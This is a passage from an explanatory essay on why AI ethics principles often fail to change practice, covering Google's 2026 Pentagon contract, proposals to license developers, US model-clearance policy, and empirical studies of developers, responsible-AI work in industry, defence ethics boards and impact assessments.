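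In 2026 Google signed a contract for classified work with the Pentagon. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language article about a BBC investigation, the contract allows any lawful government purpose except domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Even Google's 2018 pledge about weapons left room for interpretation, and it is debatable whether this contract would have broken it. A general-purpose model's principal purpose isn't to injure people, and Google had always said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

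### Principles and professional culture

A 2022 defence of AI principles accepts that they are difficult to turn into rules, but argues that critics overlook their effect on a profession's culture. Principles influence which problems people notice, which solutions they consider and what their colleagues will disapprove of. No rulebook covers every decision, so people need values to guide the rest.

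People also follow rules more fully when they believe in them. Doctors must obtain informed consent before a procedure. A doctor who cares about autonomy will check that the patient understands the options, while one who thinks "doctor knows best" may do only the minimum. On this view, AI needs binding regulation as well as principles, and the regulation will work better if developers already share its values. This is consistent with Mittelstadt's thesis that principles alone are not enough.

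The evidence is mostly an analogy with medicine, along with some general research on social norms, and includes no measurements of AI developers. The analogy may not hold because doctors who ignore the duty to avoid harm risk rejection by their profession, while AI developers don't belong to a single profession that could reject them. The history of medicine is also ambiguous. The ancient duty to do no harm did not prevent the Tuskegee syphilis study. Respect for autonomy did replace "doctor knows best", but courts were requiring informed consent during the same period, so it is hard to tell how much the principle contributed.

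Google's employees offer more direct evidence. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over its military work, told the BBC that she had lost faith in the company "being true to its stated ethical values" (BBC interviews quoted at length in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026). Published values gave Liguori a standard to hold the company to, which is the kind of influence the defence predicts. But a current employee told the BBC that people at the start of their careers could replace those who left. If the staff who care most about a principle resign, the culture may weaken just when the company needs it. Google responded that its review of public-sector contracts includes compliance with its AI principles, which no longer contain the weapons pledge.

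### Licensing people and licensing models

Mittelstadt makes five recommendations:

- Ethics initiatives should define how they expect to have an effect, with binding accountability structures and clear processes for review.
- Researchers should get more support and access to study real commercial systems, so that norms can develop from cases.
- Governments may need to license developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as facial recognition for the police.
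- AI ethics should examine organisations and their business models as well as individual developers.
- Everyone should treat ethics as a continuing process instead of looking for a technical fix.

Licensing would provide the professional sanction that AI most obviously lacks. An engineer at the bank who might lose a licence for releasing an untested model would have a strong reason to refuse, and the manager would have trouble finding another licensed engineer to do it. Mittelstadt calls it a "regulatory oddity" that we license professionals but not the people who build systems to replace them. However, earlier proposals to license computing professionals had little success. Licensing is also somewhat at odds with his advice to focus on organisations, because the engineer would lose the licence even though the manager set the deadline.

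The United States has moved towards a different kind of licensing. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on a voluntary framework for advanced AI models. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access. Later that month OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026) calls the result de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions* and sets out his full case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* emphasises the disclaimer, but the government's later actions make Conner's reading more convincing.

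Even on that reading, the government clears models and does not license the people who build them, which is more like approving a drug than licensing a doctor. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett had suggested an approach like the Food and Drug Administration's for new medicines. The government can keep a model off the market, but no engineer loses the right to work, and no developer acquires a duty to the people the model affects. The order also grew out of concern about hacking, only one of the harms that AI principles cover. As of October 2026 the government had not published the framework, so developers could not use it to learn what a good developer should do.

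## What studies of developers show and which remedies help

The comparison with medicine suggests that principles achieve little on their own. Researchers have also examined this directly by studying software developers. Most have asked developers about their work, and a few have run experiments.

### Does reading a code change decisions?

For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as a lead developer. They told 78 participants that the ACM's code of ethics was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version of the code. They told the other 90 only that the company had strong ethical standards. In each of 11 scenarios, everyone then chose between two actions or answered "unsure".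 Most scenarios came from questions programmers had posted online, on matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers.

The code made no significant difference in any scenario. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner whenever it detected an official test. In that scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would write test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

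Knowing about the scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that famous cases might influence developers where a code does not. However, they didn't assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

The experiment was a weak test of what a code can do. Participants read it briefly, made hypothetical choices and faced no penalty for ignoring it. The control group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the comparison measures only what the code added to that message. Some scenarios left little room for improvement. For example, only one of the 34 students in the control group would have copied company data to a personal drive to work at home. A larger sample might also have revealed a small effect.

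The lack of a penalty may be the most important of these limits. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, combined more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. They found that having a code made no detectable difference by itself, but that people made fewer unethical choices where the organisation enforced its code. Organisations that enforce a code may differ in other ways, such as having stricter managers, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference.

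*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) came closer to measuring effects on products. About 400 AI engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's performance in maths. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives, awareness and technical knowledge of AI ethics, then checked 8.2 million predictions for bias. Most of the bias came from biased training data. Better data also made the engineers work harder and respond more to incentives, which accounted for a third of its benefit. If the same is true of lending, a bank that wants fair decisions should probably start by paying for better records.

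### What has changed inside companies

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. They looked at the tasks meant to put AI principles into effect, known as responsible AI work, and found clear signs of progress since about 2023.

| Task | Earlier studies | Studies since about 2023 |
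|---|---|---|
| Fairness testing | Many developers had never done any, and some found bias by chance or after outside complaints | Many describe established procedures, and some teams look for bias while they are still defining the problem |
| Documentation | Often missing, or done on a developer's own initiative | More standardised, and sometimes one of the targets on which companies judge staff |
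| Fairness toolkits (software that calculates fairness measures) | Many developers had never heard of them | Many use them and adapt them to their own products |

Companies have also created dedicated jobs, such as AI ethics specialist. Developers in other roles are more likely than before to consider fairness or transparency relevant to their work. One researcher interviewed 26 people in 2020 and again in 2023, and they had noticed a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

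Most of the other comparisons are between different people in different studies, so part of the apparent progress could come from who agreed to take part. The evidence is also mostly what people say about their own work. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the papers. Only three papers observed people at work, through contextual inquiry, and only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which developed one of the toolkits whose growing use they report. This is a reason for some caution about the reported progress, although they describe the obstacles in at least as much detail.

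*Ethics by Configuration* (Gao and Banyongrakkul, 2026) avoided self-report by examining the instruction files that many developers now write for coding agents, AI systems that write software. Of 40,079 files on the code-sharing site GitHub, 39.4% contained at least one statement related to ethics. Most of these statements concerned accountability, transparency, privacy or reliability. They focused mainly on developers, maintainers and other members of the project's community, whereas public guidelines aim to protect users and society. For example, an instruction to record changes helps the next programmer more than it helps a person whose loan application the software evaluates. The files also don't show whether the agents followed the instructions.

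### What still gets in the way

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other development. More than 120 also report that the people doing responsible AI work lack expertise, so at least half must report both problems. More than 100 report that the available policies and tools are too abstract. These counts show how often researchers heard each complaint, not how much damage each problem does.

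Low priority mostly means too little time, money and staff. Teams have to test for fairness on schedules that product managers set, and senior leaders push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Startups have the most trouble because they are trying to survive. The bank manager who ships an untested lending model on Friday therefore seems fairly typical.

A team can have a clear rule and plenty of time and still lack the expertise to follow it. In one study that Deng and colleagues cite, developers tried to make a model fair by deleting data on people's sex. This often fails because a model can infer sex from other details, such as occupation. In another study, developers ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair. Fairness measures often conflict, so a team that tries enough of them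 has a good chance of finding one that its model passes.

From the earliest studies to the latest, people have complained that AI ethics principles are too abstract. A 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives found that companies struggled to apply large technology firms' published guidelines, largely because these aren't tied to particular stages of development. Staff interviewed in 2024 and 2025 had similar trouble with their own companies' policies. Most AI ethics tools check the outputs of a finished model and give little help with earlier decisions, such as how to define the problem or label the data.

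Most of the studies cover older kinds of AI that sort or score people. Generative AI probably makes all of this harder. A lending model gives each applicant a score that the bank can compare across groups, but a chatbot can produce almost any text, and it is often unclear which groups it might harm. Responsibility is also more divided. A company that builds on another firm's model may not know how it was trained, and the firm that trained it may never see the finished product's user data. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the older findings apply, and they want more research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

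### Is "gap" the right word?

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, think it is too simple to say that people first settle what a principle requires and then fail to do it, as the word "gap" suggests. They interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. People in this field broadly share a commitment to ending exploitation, so indifference can't explain most of their disagreements.

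Two interviewees had almost opposite views of privacy. One works on a chatbot that gives information to people who may be victims. Its designers assume that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, doesn't collect IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a button for leaving quickly. The other is an investigator who searches the dark web and other sources for signs of trafficking. The investigator combines as much data as possible and regards protecting data "at all costs" as a hindrance to the cause. To the investigator, privacy mostly means looking after data that investigators already hold.

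The chatbot's designers and the investigator could both sincerely endorse a principle that AI should respect privacy and prevent harm. The designers avoid leaving traces because an abuser could find them, while the investigator wants traces because they lead to abusers. Better compliance wouldn't reduce this difference, because each already does what they think the principle requires.

This is good evidence that a shared commitment doesn't settle what to do. But other interviewees fit the usual picture of a gap between principles and practice quite well. One researcher developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour concluded that doing it responsibly would require working closely with its intended users. The researcher's fellowship provided neither the resources nor the connections for this, and the prototype was never finished. An interviewee from a commercial platform said that "we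 still need to drive revenue first".

Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore replace the single gap with four points at which an ethical concern can get lost. People may not notice it, decide that something else matters more, lack the power to act on it, or address it in a system that others later change or abandon. Fourteen interviews can't show how common each problem is. The researchers also relied on people's own accounts and did not interview any survivors of trafficking.

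### Interpreting a principle for one kind of decision

If abstraction is the problem, organisations need a way to turn principles into requirements. Military guidance shows that this step is easily missed. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) examines American and Australian documents meant to put defence AI principles into practice. One US guide includes a question about whether staff have "clearly defined tasks" but gives no criteria for a good answer. The American guidance also leaves practitioners to resolve conflicts between principles, even if they have no training in ethics.

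*From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) proposes giving this job to an independent ethics board that includes the military, technology suppliers, civil society and organisations such as the Red Cross. The board first divides a system's life into stages, from procurement to retirement, and lists the ethical risks and the people accountable at each. It then interprets each principle by its purpose, much as some courts interpret a constitution, and derives requirements for each stage. Finally, it decides how to balance the principles for different uses.

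They illustrate this with the UK Ministry of Defence's principle of human-centricity. It requires the ministry to assess how AI affects people and to make those effects as positive as possible, "while taking account of military necessity". The board would take its purpose to be respect for the people a system affects and for the environment, balanced against military need. Before a purchase could move to the design stage, the board might then require:

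- an analysis of the ethical risks and an effective plan for reducing them
- a cost–benefit analysis showing that the system has military value and that any breaches of rights are proportionate
- evidence that the system is more sustainable than the alternatives
- evidence that the supplier is transparent and keeps traceable records.

The board would also decide how strictly to apply each requirement. If a supplier is secretive, it may be impossible to tell who is responsible when a system fails. That matters much more for a weapon than for a system that manages supplies, so the board would allow the weapon's supplier less leeway.

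A procurement officer could do far more with this list than with the principle. But "proportionate" is about as contested as "fair", so somebody still has to make a difficult judgement. The main gain is that a board with civilian members makes that judgement rather than an engineer with a deadline. Starting from tensions can help people find such conflicts, while this method also specifies who resolves them.

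Nobody has measured whether the method changes any product. Taddeo and colleagues call their requirements "purely hypothetical", because no such board produced them. They also accept that the method won't work without an institution that enforces the results, so by itself it does little about the low priority given to ethics. The ministry sponsored the research, and Taddeo sits on its ethics advisory board.

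### Assessing impacts

In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) give five explanations for the gap. AI's effects are more complex than engineers tend to assume, responsibility is spread across many people, different disciplines approach the problem differently, there are too many untested tools, and companies separate their technical staff from those who think about social effects. As a remedy, they propose an impact assessment that a mixed team would repeat throughout a system's life.

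They recommend an IEEE standard that they helped develop. A team first considers who might use the system and whom it might harm, then asks users and other affected people about its effects. It then chooses indicators and tracks them over time. The standard covers 12 areas of well-being, including health, work, community and the environment. A bank that followed it might discover that some applicants turned down by its lending model had to move house as a result, which a test of approval rates would not reveal.

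An assessment like this measures a product's effects on people, which most other remedies don't attempt. To learn whether assessments lead to better products, someone would have to compare similar products developed with and without one. Schiff and colleagues offer a case study of AI for restoring forests, which can illustrate the method but can't provide this comparison. They also say that researchers have not tested existing tools enough to know which work best, or where.

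### Designing tools with the people who use them

Some tools fail because they don't fit the work. Of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 19 proposed tools or processes for a particular use, industry or stage of development, and the researchers designed many of these with practitioners. For example, one group worked with 10 AI practitioners on Farsight, which helps people identify possible harms while building a prototype with a language model. Another designed an impact assessment template with developers and compliance specialists, who liked that it was practical and matched the EU AI Act's requirements.

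Tools like these can make a principle more concrete and give engineers and lawyers a common document to discuss. They may also help when ethics work is a low priority, by reducing the time it takes. If the bank's fairness test took two hours instead of two weeks, the manager could have run it before Friday's release.

The evidence is mostly about whether practitioners find the tools useful. This matters because an unused tool helps nobody, but people can like a tool that has no effect on what they release. Deng and colleagues report no measured improvement in products and call for researchers to test tools under real working conditions.

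### Giving managers a reason to pay

These remedies do little unless managers fund them. Practitioners told researchers that they try to persuade managers by citing the company's reputation and long-term profits, customer demand for responsible AI, and regulation. But the profit argument gives a company no reason to act when responsible AI isn't profitable. Some companies have adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity.

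Regulation gives managers a reason to act on ethics principles that doesn't depend on what customers want. Privacy came first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, which Deng and colleagues attribute partly to existing privacy laws. Even the prospect of regulation has led companies to write policies, create jobs and set aside money. The EU's postponement of its rules on high-risk AI may therefore have weakened the case of staff who were using those rules to argue for a budget, but the review covers too early a period to tell.

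Regulation can also produce paperwork that changes very little. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American companies responded to anti-discrimination law by setting up personnel procedures, which courts accepted as evidence of good faith even where the underlying practices stayed the same. Deng and colleagues see signs that responsible AI work may be following this pattern, with new committees and documents that don't always influence what a company releases.

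They describe effects of regulation on budgets, staffing and policies, but they don't report a measured effect on products. They suggest that regulators should ask companies to show how they acted on the risks they found. A completed test report would then no longer be enough for the bank, which would have to show what it changed in the lending model after the test. Those records would also give researchers some of the evidence on products that they now lack.
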